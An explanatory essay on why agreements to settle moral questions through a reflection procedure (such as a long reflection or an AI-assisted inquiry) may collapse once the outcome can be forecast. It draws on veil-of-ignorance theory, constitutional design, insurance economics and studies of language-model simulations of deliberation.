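# Why an agreement on how to settle moral questions may break once its outcome can be forecast

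## What is being agreed, and why agree in ignorance?

A reflection procedure is an agreed process for working out which values to act on. People propose such procedures for large, morally contested decisions that are hard to reverse, such as what kinds of beings should exist in the far future or how to use the resources beyond Earth. Groups that disagree about the answers may still agree on a way of finding them, and promise in advance to act on the result. The promise is easiest to make while nobody can tell whose values the procedure will favour. Constitutions are similar in this respect, and much of the relevant theory comes from political philosophy, economics and constitutional law, where writers have long asked what people would accept if they did not know what their own position would be.

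### Three reflection procedures

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection". They hold that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, it should spend a long time finding out what is in fact valuable, rather than immediately arranging the universe to suit its present values. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long. Ord writes of centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill of perhaps a million. The entry also records an objection by Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that making humanity safe would itself require irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and cognitive enhancement, which advocates want to leave to the reflection. If the objection is right, rival groups will have to settle a lot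 between them before anyone has reflected much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed in 2004 that an AI system do most of the work of settling moral questions. Under his "coherent extrapolated volition", the system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act on those wishes that still largely agree after these changes. People would not have to go through the deliberation themselves, because the system would estimate where it would have led.

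In the third kind of procedure, people deliberate and advanced AI systems advise them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how each person could use abundant machine thought to run billions of personal reflection processes. Each process would simulate millions of years of thinking from a different starting point. The advisers could also correct the factual mistakes and plain reasoning errors that underlie much apparent moral disagreement.

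Forethought doubts that every careful procedure for settling moral questions would lead to the same answer. If they all did, the choice among them would be a matter of speed and cost. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in heading puts them far apart. Similarly, on this view, people agree today partly because they have reflected so little, and partly because health, wealth and freedom serve almost any goal. The agreement may fail once technology lets people pursue exactly what they each value for its own sake.

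Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. The procedures also require choices about how to repair inconsistent beliefs, how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple theory, and how far people are willing to move from their present views. Some groups will accept only a procedure that cannot overturn a starting commitment, such as one to a religion or to the interests of biological humans.

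This argument is strongest if there are no moral truths independent of what people think. Forethought allows that beliefs are more likely to converge if there are such truths, though many people may decline to act on a correct view that seems alien to them. We don't need to settle whether such truths exist, because an agreement can run into trouble whenever the parties expect two procedures to reach different conclusions.

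### Choosing when the results are predictable

Suppose three groups must choose between a public deliberation and an AI-assisted inquiry. Each group uses its own values to score the future that each procedure would lead to, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

| Procedure | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public deliberation | 90 | 90 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
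| AI-assisted inquiry | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Once the groups have seen this table, A and B will back the deliberation and C will back the inquiry. Each group can pick the larger number in its own column without asking which procedure involves better reasoning. The groups are then choosing between outcomes when they vote on procedures, which puts them back in the moral dispute they wanted a procedure to settle.

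The political philosopher John Rawls found the same fault in John Locke's version of the social contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Locke's parties know their sex, wealth, talents and religion when they bargain. The wealthy and powerful can use that knowledge to get good terms for themselves, and Locke ends up accepting a constitutional monarchy as legitimate even though only men with enough property have political rights in it.

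The proposal is therefore to restore ignorance first. Restored ignorance is uncertainty about whom a procedure will favour, deliberately reintroduced so that the parties choose impartially. In the example, someone removes the names from the columns. Each group must then decide which row it prefers without knowing which of the three scores will be its own.

The groups could instead bargain with full knowledge. Forethought imagines people with ordinary moral views taking the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing, take every other reachable galaxy. Both would get a future close to the best they can conceive. Agreeing in ignorance adds little when such a division is possible, but it adds more when everyone must live under a single result or when each party would hold out for a larger share.

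### The veil of ignorance and the veil of uncertainty

People choose rules behind a veil of ignorance when they do not know which position they will occupy under those rules. The phrase is John Rawls's, but the economist John Harsanyi also reasoned from this condition and drew the opposite lesson.

Harsanyi held, as *Original position arguments* recounts, that a chooser in complete ignorance should give every outcome the same probability and maximise expected utility. With *n* positions, of which position *i* has utility *u<sub>i</sub>*, each position has probability 1/*n*, and the chooser ranks arrangements by

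(*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*,

which is average utility. In the table the deliberation scores 65 and the inquiry 55, so Harsanyi's chooser takes the deliberation. The sum makes sense only if the groups' scores share a common scale, a strong assumption when each score expresses a different morality.

Rawls instead had his parties compare the worst positions and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule called maximin. The lowest score is 15 under the deliberation and 50 under the inquiry, so a party who follows maximin chooses the inquiry. (The example borrows only the form of Rawls's reasoning, since he applied the rule to goods such as income and wealth, not to the success of moral views.) Taking the names off the columns therefore removes one source of disagreement, but parties who are equally ignorant and equally impartial can still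 disagree about how much risk to take.

Harsanyi and Rawls also hide different amounts of information from the people choosing. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances, and the only thing hidden is which of these people the chooser is. Rawls's parties know general facts of economics, psychology and biology, but not their class, their talents, the history of their society or even their own conception of a good life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls wanted this thicker veil because existing desires may come from unjust conditions, as racially prejudiced preferences do, and a procedure that takes such desires as given will carry the prejudice into its result. This matters especially for groups choosing a reflection procedure, because the procedure is meant to examine the values they bring to it.

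In a 1962 chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, online as Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wanted to describe a kind of ignorance that real people might have. The people they describe know who they are but cannot foresee whether they will be on the winning or the losing side of the many decisions to come. The later literature calls this condition a veil of uncertainty.

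A person in that condition weighs two costs. Let *N<sub>a</sub>* be the number of members, out of a group of *N*, who must consent before the group acts. The cost that person *i* expects from decisions that go against him, *C<sub>i</sub>*, falls as *N<sub>a</sub>* rises, reaching zero under unanimity. The cost of reaching decisions, *D<sub>i</sub>*, rises with *N<sub>a</sub>*, and rises steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for the whole gain. The person prefers the *N<sub>a</sub>* that minimizes *C<sub>i</sub>* + *D<sub>i</sub>*. People's estimates will differ, but argument can reduce the disagreement because it is about how rules work rather than whom they should favor.

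Buchanan and Tullock then work out what it would take for a self-interested person to back a partisan rule instead, and list six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The person can predict which issues will come up.
2. The person can predict how the generally best rule would decide some of them.
3. Some of those decisions are worse for the person than the decisions of another rule would be.
4. A specific rival rule exists that would decide them better.
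5. The gain on those issues outweighs any loss on all the others, and any loss of efficiency.
6. Everyone else can be brought to agree to the rival rule.

They concede that the first four often hold. The fifth would require a person to know almost everything about the issues to come, and the sixth gives the other members a veto.

The fifth condition is much easier to meet when the choice is about values for the long-run future. A constitution governs many decisions over time, about taxes, roads and schools, and someone who loses one vote can expect to win another. A reflection procedure may deliver only one verdict, so anyone who can forecast it can forecast nearly everything at stake. The other groups still have a veto, but a veto alone produces deadlock rather than an impartial choice.

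Buchanan and Tullock also limit their theory to parties who meet as rough equals. If a society is split into lasting blocs and one already has more power, the members of that bloc have no economic reason to accept rules that give the others an equal part. Even in less divided societies, people may not be very uncertain about how rules will affect them. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), otherwise sympathetic to Buchanan's approach, thinks that people can often work out precisely what they would gain or lose from a new set of rules.

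### How actual rules produce ignorance

Legislators and judges cannot forget who they are, but some legal rules keep them from knowing whom their decisions will help. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001) collected such rules from the United States Constitution. He distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. In the first, which is Rawls's thought experiment, the decision-maker knows that a policy favours A over B, but not whether she will turn out to be A or B. In the second, she knows that she is A, but not whether A or B will gain more. Real constitutions mostly rely on the second kind. Groups with firm moral convictions will have to do the same, since they cannot unlearn their values but may be unable to predict a procedure's outcome.

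Vermeule describes several tactics for creating this uncertainty. Prospectivity means making rules before the events they govern. The Ex Post Facto Clauses, which forbid retroactive punishment, stop legislators from looking back to see who would suffer under a new criminal law. Generality means writing rules that apply to everyone. The Bill of Attainder Clauses bar legislatures from punishing particular people or groups without a court hearing. Neither tactic is enough alone. A law condemning to death all who have stolen in the past is general, but a legislator who has never stolen knows that it cannot touch him. Legislators would also know whom they were targeting if they passed a law against future thefts by anyone named Vermeule, even though that law is prospective.

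Durability works by making a decision stand for so long that the people making it can't be sure whom it will favour. Under the doctrine of precedent, a judge who upholds a left-wing dissenter's free-speech claim today may have to uphold a right-wing dissenter's claim later. George Mason made a similar appeal at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, telling the delegates that within a few years their descendants would be spread through the lowest classes of society. Vermeule is sceptical of the effect, because people who care more about the near future will choose whatever serves them soon and ignore the uncertain later consequences. Many of Mason's fellow delegates, from small states and large, did pursue their short-term interests, and the Convention had to settle its major choices partly by open bargaining.

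Delay addresses that weakness by excluding the near future. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment postpones any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so a member with an unsafe seat cannot tell whether a raise will go to him or to a rival. Randomisation is the most direct tactic. Courts use it to select jury pools, but Vermeule finds hardly any of it in constitutional law, perhaps because designers who trust reason dislike leaving matters to chance.

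All these tactics trade information for impartiality. Vermeule observes that if every law took effect ten years after its passage, legislators would be far more impartial, but the country would be governed by laws written without knowledge of its present condition. Reflection procedures face a sharp form of this trade-off. Learning where a procedure leads is one of the main ways to learn whether it works, so parties who are prevented from seeing that it favours group A may also fail to see that it is broken.

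### Temporary ignorance and a lasting agreement

Rawls's parties choose principles that will govern their relations permanently and override law, custom and self-interest. He could ask for so much because the agreement is hypothetical. Ronald Dworkin and others objected that an agreement nobody has made cannot bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls replied that the agreement was meant to clarify what people already believe about justice, not to create new obligations. He did worry about what happens when real citizens live under the principles. He thought a conception of justice should "generate its own support", so that people who grow up under it come to want to comply.

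Groups that adopt a reflection procedure make an actual promise, and they go on learning after they make it. Before anyone carries out the result, they may receive a leaked forecast, which is a prediction of where the procedure will end. They are then no longer ignorant of the outcome, but the agreement is still supposed to hold. Vermeule notes a legal version of this problem. Later decision-makers know more than earlier ones about the effects of a rule. That knowledge is a good reason to let them revise the rule, but it also lets them overturn whatever disadvantages them, and outsiders struggle to tell a justified revision from a self-serving one.

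Suppose that the three groups chose the public deliberation in ignorance, each expecting a score of 65. This is the agreement judged ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome. A forecast then shows which group can expect which score. Groups A and B are winners, because they can now expect more, by their own values, than they did before. Group C is a loser, because it can now expect less by its own values. Judged ex post, with the outcome known, the agreement gives C only 15.

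C's next move depends partly on its fallback, meaning what it can expect if the agreement collapses. The fallback might be 5 if collapse would bring war, or 30 if C could go its own way. C may ask for renegotiation, in which the parties replace the agreed terms with new ones that all of them accept. The new terms might, for example, give C a share of the resources whatever the deliberation concludes. C may instead defect, which means breaking or leaving the agreement without the others' consent.

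## How could a forecast of the outcome get out, and could it be kept in?

Group C learned its likely score of 15 from a leaked forecast. Parties can also learn the likely outcome without a leak, by simulating the people who will deliberate, reading the procedure's interim results, commissioning a private forecast, or drawing conclusions from how other parties behave.

### Four routes

Someone can simulate a deliberation by collecting what the deliberators have said about themselves, instructing a language model to answer as each of them, and having these stand-ins debate before the real people do. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models at Google DeepMind to represent individuals in a group seeking consensus. They wanted the models to take part on people's behalf, but a party could use similar models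 to rehearse the decision.

Interim results can reveal the outcome without any AI. In 2017 a South Korean citizen panel considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among panel members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion. Anyone who saw the second survey could have predicted the result.

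Early surveys are often less informative than that. The Korean panel was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample of citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), substantial shifts in average opinion are not uncommon in such polls. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of online deliberations, found that many standard mathematical models of opinion change fail to explain how participants' views mixed.

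A party may also hold a forecast that nobody else has, perhaps because it paid for better data or supplies the AI system that the procedure uses. Even if it keeps the forecast to itself, its conduct can reveal it. Suppose the other groups think there is a 50% chance that party A has seen a favourable forecast. They also think A would oppose every amendment to the agreement 80% of the time if it had seen one, and 20% of the time if it had not. If A then opposes every amendment, they should raise their estimate to 80%. A can avoid this only by behaving the same way whatever it knows, which means giving up some of the advantage of knowing.

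### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will reveal it, even when no law requires them to. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

Suppose each of many groups has a forecast of its own score and can prove the forecast is genuine. Each score is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Each group wants outsiders to think its score is high, because potential allies and donors prefer to support a group they expect to win.

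1. If every group keeps quiet, outsiders credit each with the average, 50.
2. Groups with 90 or 70 can do better than that, so they publish.
3. Outsiders now infer that a silent group has 50, 30 or 10, which averages 30. Groups with 50 therefore publish.
4. The remaining silent groups have 30 or 10, which averages 20. Groups with 30 publish.
5. Only groups with 10 are still silent, and everyone knows it.

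The argument holds only if groups can prove what their forecasts show and lose nothing by publishing them. Outsiders must also know that every group has a forecast, read the forecasts in the same way, and draw the right conclusion when a group stays silent.

Relaxing one condition can stop the process halfway. Suppose half the groups have no forecast and outsiders can't tell which. Groups with forecasts of 90, 70 or 50 still publish. A silent group may have a forecast of 30 or 10, but it is more likely to have none, in which case its expected score is 50. Outsiders therefore expect a silent group to score about 41, so a group with a forecast of 30 does better by staying silent.

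The argument also fails when a party can't be sure what its audience wants to hear, a case CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses. Parties to a reflection procedure are likely to face this problem often. A's allies would welcome proof that A will win, but the same proof might persuade C to leave, so A may prefer to say nothing. C, by contrast, may want to publish bad news to ask for better terms. If outsiders knew that only losers publish, they would take silence as a sign of a winner. When they can't tell which motive is at work, they can infer much less from silence.

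Even so, forecasts of a moral procedure are harder to contain than facts about goods for sale. A seller who proves the quality of one car reveals nothing about the next seller's car, but a forecast of a procedure's conclusion is useful to every group, because each can judge that conclusion by its own values. One disclosure is therefore enough to inform them all, and it could come from a researcher with no stake in the result.

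### How well can AI models predict people's judgements?

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate individuals. The researchers have since updated it with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. The researchers then gave the model each person's interview and some of their survey answers, and asked it to predict the rest.

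The model chose the right answer 72.8% of the time. Given only demographic facts such as age and race, it was right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 59.3% that comes from always picking the most common answer. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The full simulation's accuracy was therefore about two thirds of the way from guessing the most common answer to people's own consistency. However, the extra information did not improve its predictions of how people played economic games for real money.

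Models predict a person's answers less well when the questions are less like those they have already seen answered. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", models that receive one real person's past answers to more than 500 questions and respond as that person. It compared each twin with its human on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information, while random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' at only 0.20 on average.

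These numbers show why a high accuracy score can mislead. A model can score well by predicting what people in general tend to say, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) concludes that low average error is not in itself evidence that a model has captured the individual. The twins can probably be improved, though. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the dataset behind Peng and colleagues' twins and replaced the raw survey transcripts with a learned summary of each person. With a small model, this raised the share of exactly correct answers in one survey wave from 57.3% to 62.3%.

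A group that wants to know whether it will lose needs to predict totals more than individuals. The evidence on totals is more favourable to forecasters, but it is mixed. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) tested personas built from members of a survey panel against the same people's later answers. The personas helped with the overall distribution of answers but remained limited for individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3% of cases. When Jang and colleagues compared 640 Korean personas with national surveys, the personas matched the direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons. The European system had trained on surveys from the same families as those in its test, whereas the Korean personas were based only on written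 profiles. Someone forecasting a moral inquiry would have no earlier inquiries of the same family to train a system on.

### Predicting what a deliberating group will conclude

All these studies predict what people think now. Forecasting the outcome of a reflection procedure requires predicting how people will change their minds, which current models do badly.

For the nuclear panel, Jang and colleagues used each of six language models to build 498 agents from real first-round survey records. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

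| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |
| After discussion, with agents told their person's first answer | 59.2% | 43.2–53.8% |

All six models predicted the wrong winner in the ordinary debate, even though each could correctly state the real panel's recommendation when asked directly. Agents who never saw one another's arguments reached much the same positions, so something other than the exchange of reasons moved most of them. When the agents were told the original answers of the people they simulated, five of the six models predicted the right winner, but mostly because the agents stuck to whatever they had been told. The simulated discussion was also much thinner than the real one, which had moderators and expert presentations.

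*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested five language models against the results of America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters studied and discussed national policy. Afterwards the voters were slightly less hostile to the opposing party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model simulated the voters using their demographic profiles and the event's briefing materials. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Those of three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times too much, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed. GPT-5.1 did much better on policy, where it got the direction of change wrong on 26% of questions, compared with four of the five questions about the other party. These models are no longer the newest, and they read the briefings but did not go through anything like the event itself. Still, the errors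 were worst on questions involving group loyalties, which rival moral groups also have.

Simulated groups may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each person was replaced with an agent that started from that person's answer. Among the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups using a DeepSeek model in its ordinary mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. A party relying on such a simulation might expect a clear verdict where real people would stay divided.

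### From a three-day discussion to years of moral inquiry

These tests differ greatly from a long moral inquiry. The panels met for days and answered fixed questions, and researchers could check the simulations against known results. An inquiry lasting decades would change its participants and its questions, and would depend on arguments nobody has made yet. Jia and Sharma found that personas do worst on subjective questions, on questions where people differ widely, and for people whose answers are rare, all of which are common in moral inquiry.

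Small errors may also grow. Suppose an inquiry has ten stages, each building on the last, and a forecaster has a 90% chance of getting each stage right given the stages before it. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Real inquiries might correct some wrong turns, which would help the forecaster, but they might also magnify others. A commenter on the online essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that if a person sets out to learn many facts before settling ethics, the order of those facts will change the person, so slight variants of one reflection process will strongly disagree. AI models can also be sensitive to small changes, even on a short task. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the four cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same, the share of reasoning-mode groups that agreed on the right answer fell from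 84.0% to 24.7%, and the share that agreed on a wrong one rose from 12.0% to 74.0%.

If an inquiry is this sensitive to the details of how it runs, nobody can predict its exact conclusion without knowing those details exactly. But there are two reasons not to rely on this to protect the agreement.

The first is that a party may not need to know the exact conclusion. C could simulate a thousand slightly different versions of the procedure and count how often it loses. C learns little if it loses in 500 of them, but if it loses in 950, it can expect to lose the real one, even if the versions' results differ on nearly everything else (assuming the simulations are any good).

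Second, the evidence above concerns AI models imitating humans. If the agreed procedure is itself an AI-run inquiry, a party with the same model, instructions and data can simply run it early. The accuracy of that forecast depends on how closely two runs of the same system agree, which can't be inferred from a poor record at predicting Korean citizens. The designers could withhold the final instructions until the last moment, but whoever writes them could still run the procedure early. The AI-assisted inquiry may therefore be easier to forecast than human deliberation, which may remain unpredictable for a long time.

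### Bans and sealed forecasts

The parties could agree not to make forecasts, but such a ban would be hard to enforce because a simulation needs little equipment. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* runs on a laptop or a single graphics card. A ban would also have to cover interim results, which the parties could not hide while keeping the deliberation public. If only some parties obeyed the ban, those who broke it would have forecasts that the others lacked.

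A ban might still do some good, because a party that publishes a forbidden forecast admits to breaking the rules. Even a party with good news therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Silence then need not mean bad news, and the unravelling process may never start. But the ban would not stop a party from quietly acting on what it knows.

Vermeule argues that rules that keep decision-makers uncertain, such as those that use delay or durability, reduce their "energy" as well as their bias. People who can't tell what they stand to gain have less reason to act. A strict ban might therefore also lead groups to put less money and effort into the procedure, or to stop checking whether it is being run well.

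As a compromise, the parties can let a trustee commission forecasts and keep them sealed until the result has been carried out. They can then compare the forecasts with the outcome, and the trustee can look for signs that the procedure is faulty. The trustee should have nothing to gain from either result, as conflict-of-interest rules require. Vermeule distinguishes these rules from those that create ignorance, because a conflict-of-interest rule lets decision-makers know exactly who benefits, as long as they don't benefit themselves.

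Sealing a forecast keeps only that copy secret, so if it came from public surveys and a widely available model, any party can produce another. The trustee's conduct can also leak information. If the trustee has the power to halt the procedure when a forecast shows that one group will suffer a disaster, the parties can infer from a halt that such a forecast exists, and from each month without a halt that it doesn't. Sealing therefore works best when the forecast depends on something only the trustee has, such as confidential interviews or the final instructions for an AI inquiry, and when the trustee cannot act on the forecast before the procedure ends.

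### Drawing lots

The remaining idea is to accept that forecasts will get out and to use a lottery to create new uncertainty. For example, all three groups could know their scores under both procedures and agree to choose between the procedures by tossing a fair coin.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score before the toss | 70 | 72.5 | 37.5 |
| If the coin picks public deliberation | 90 | 90 | 15 |
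| If the coin picks AI-assisted inquiry | 50 | 55 | 60 |

Nobody knows who will lose until the coin is tossed. If it picks the deliberation, C's prospects fall by 22.5 points. If it picks the inquiry, A's fall by 20 and B's by 17.5. Because the groups already have the forecasts, they learn who will lose as soon as the coin lands. Without forecasts, they would not know who stood to lose anyway, so the toss would add nothing.

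Suppose C's fallback is 30. C has good reason to accept the lottery, which offers it 37.5 on average. Once the coin has picked the deliberation, C can expect 15 by staying and 30 by leaving. The lottery got C to sign, but it gives C no reason to stay. (How confident C would have to be in a forecast before leaving is a matter for the next section.)

Holding the draw later gives a loser less time to act. The groups could run both procedures to the end and toss the coin just before carrying out one of the results. This helps if they can carry out the result at once, as with a single irreversible launch, but much less if carrying it out takes centuries of cooperation, because C then has centuries to change its mind.

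Many small draws would work better than one large one. Suppose the future were divided into 100 equal parts, with a separate coin toss for each, and every group scored each part as in the table and cared about the average. C's average would probably fall within a few points of 37.5, and C would have well under a 1% chance of ending below its fallback of 30. But this works only if different parts of the future can follow different moral views, because a single verdict for everyone allows only one draw. If they can, the groups could also bargain openly.

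## Why does a forecast make losers want to reopen the agreement?

A forecast of defeat puts group C in much the same position as losing a coin toss would, except that the forecast can be wrong. C has to weigh the chance that it will still win against the safety of its fallback.

### How sure a loser must be before leaving

In an invented example, two groups adopt a reflection procedure that is equally likely to favour either of them. Each scores the resulting future from 0 to 1 by its own values. The winner gets *W* = 0.9, the loser gets *L* = 0.3, and each gets a fallback of *f* = 0.4 if the agreement collapses. When they sign, each group expects (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, which is more than 0.4, so both have reason to sign.

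Suppose one group then sees a forecast and concludes that it will lose with probability *q*. Staying in the agreement is now worth *qL* + (1 − *q*)*W* to it, and it does better by leaving if that is less than *f*. It therefore prefers to leave when

*q* > (*W* − *f*) / (*W* − *L*).

Here the threshold is 0.5 / 0.6 = 5/6, or about 83%. For group C, which would score 90 under the public deliberation if it won and 15 if it lost, and has a fallback of 30, the threshold is 60/75, or 80%. If collapse would bring war and reduce C's fallback to 5, C would stay even if it were certain to lose.

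In the two-group example, the threshold changes a lot with the fallback:

| Fallback | A group leaves if its chance of losing is above |
|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | never leaves |
| 0.35 | 92% |
| 0.40 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.55 | 58% |

With a fallback of 0.55, the agreement is still worth signing, but a forecast that is right 60% of the time is enough to break it.

Weak forecasts can also add up. Suppose a forecast names the right winner 75% of the time. A group that sees itself named as the loser puts its chance of losing at 75%, and stays. If a second forecast is equally accurate, independent of the first, and gives the same answer, the odds of losing go from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. That is a 90% chance, and the group leaves. (Forecasters who use the same model or the same surveys tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement counts for less.)

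An agreement can lose its advantage before the forecast arrives. Suppose both groups expect an accurate forecast to come out before anyone carries out the result. Each knows that the group forecast to lose will then leave, and that both will end up with 0.4. The agreement is therefore worth 0.4 to each group when they sign it, no better than having no agreement.

### What the winner would pay

If the agreement collapses, the winner falls from 0.9 to 0.4, a loss of 0.5. The loser gains only 0.1 by leaving. Suppose the winner can transfer something both groups value, such as a share of resources, and each unit it gives up is worth one unit to the loser. The loser will then stay for any transfer above 0.1, and the winner will give up anything up to 0.5. A transfer of 0.3 splits the gain from keeping the agreement evenly and leaves each group with 0.6, which is what it expected at the start.

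So a leak doesn't have to end the agreement, and if the groups are equally strong, it doesn't have to make the agreement less valuable to either of them. But the size of the payment now depends on who can hold out longer and who has the better fallback. The groups agreed before they knew the outcome so that these advantages wouldn't matter.

A forecast gives an advantage to the group with the better fallback. Suppose A would get 0.5 if the agreement collapsed and B would get 0.2. Both sign, since each expects 0.6. If the forecast favours A, B stays without compensation because 0.3 is better than 0.2, and A gets its full 0.9. If the forecast favours B, A threatens to leave, and B has to give it at least 0.2 to stay, which leaves A with at least 0.5 and B with at most 0.7. Once both groups anticipate this, A expects at least 0.7 from the agreement and B at most 0.5, although the written terms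 treat them identically. Rawls objected to Locke's social contract because strong parties could use what they knew about themselves to get better terms, and A does the same here after signing.

Each group also gains by improving its fallback before the forecast comes out, perhaps by arming itself or building up resources it could take with it. If the agreement holds, both groups lose whatever either spends on this.

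Sometimes the winner cannot compensate the loser. If the procedure settles what kinds of beings will exist everywhere, the winner may have no separate share to offer. The loser may also refuse any compensation for consenting to something it considers an atrocity. In either case, the loser leaves and both groups fall back to 0.4.

### How news destroys insurance

Economists have described a similar loss in insurance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals made before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, gives an example. Two parties face two equally likely outcomes. In one, A ends up with 100 units of resources and B with 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Each values resources at their square root, so 100 units are worth 10 and 25 units are worth 5. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 7.5. If they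 agree to share equally, each is sure of 62.5 units, worth about 7.9.

Now suppose that somebody announces, before the parties sign, who will get the 100 units. The winner no longer has any reason to share, and the other party has nothing to offer. Judged from before the announcement, each party's prospects are back to 7.5.

Hirshleifer (1971) drew the general conclusion in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that, in a market where people only exchange goods, those who dislike risk are better off without news that comes out before they trade. A community of such people "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the news.

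This result depends on when the news arrives. Hirshleifer also considered people who have already made all the trades they want by then. The news does no harm in that case, because whoever had the bad luck already holds a claim on whoever had the good luck. A leaked forecast also reaches the groups after they have signed, but they may not be able to rely on their agreement as Hirshleifer's traders can rely on their claims. If nothing stops a party from leaving, its signature gives the others much less than a claim, and the news does nearly as much damage as if they had never signed.

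Hirshleifer found that news also has a benefit when people can act on it. If farmers learn next year's weather, they can all plant the right crop, and that gain may outweigh the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a later working paper in economics, describes the same conflict, in which public information makes it harder for people to share risks but lets each of them prepare for the shock alone. In a reflection procedure, a forecast might give a group heading for a loss time to protect what it cares about most, or help everyone discover a fault in the procedure.

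A person can gain from a forecast that nobody else has. In a worked example, Hirshleifer gave everyone the same holdings of corn and the same beliefs about which of two states of the world would come about. Each person's expected utility was 9.54. It stayed at 9.54 if everybody learned the true state, because nobody could then gain by trading. If only one person was going to learn it, that person's expected utility rose to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they could also speculate on the coming change in prices. The whole gain came from the other traders. Rival groups likewise have reason to spend money on private forecasts, even if the groups together gain nothing from them.

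Hirshleifer added that a speculator who has already placed his bets wants the news to come out. Similarly, a group with a private forecast could strengthen its fallback while the others still think the result is uncertain, then publish the forecast when it is ready to bargain.

Overconfidence can even lead rivals to commission a forecast together. Hirshleifer imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society information worth $5. An owner who values winning at $90 wouldn't pay for the race alone, but several owners who are each convinced that their horse is the fastest will share the cost. Moral groups often believe that careful thought will vindicate them, so they may all welcome a forecast that is certain to disappoint some of them.

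### The great-power model

Forethought applies the insurance argument to a much larger deal. In its example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others, during a period of very rapid AI progress. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. The two countries could instead agree in advance to divide the 10,000.

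The model measures utility as the base-10 logarithm of a country's resources, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same. The victor then gets a utility of 4 and the loser gets 0. If a country has probability *p* of winning, racing is worth 4*p* to it, which is also the value of a guaranteed 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units. At even odds this is only 100 units. Each country would therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100, and a deal leaves 9,800 units to divide between them beyond those minimums. In general the gain from a deal is

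10,000 − 10<sup>4*p*</sup> − 10<sup>4(1−*p*)</sup>.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite will accept | Least the other side will accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

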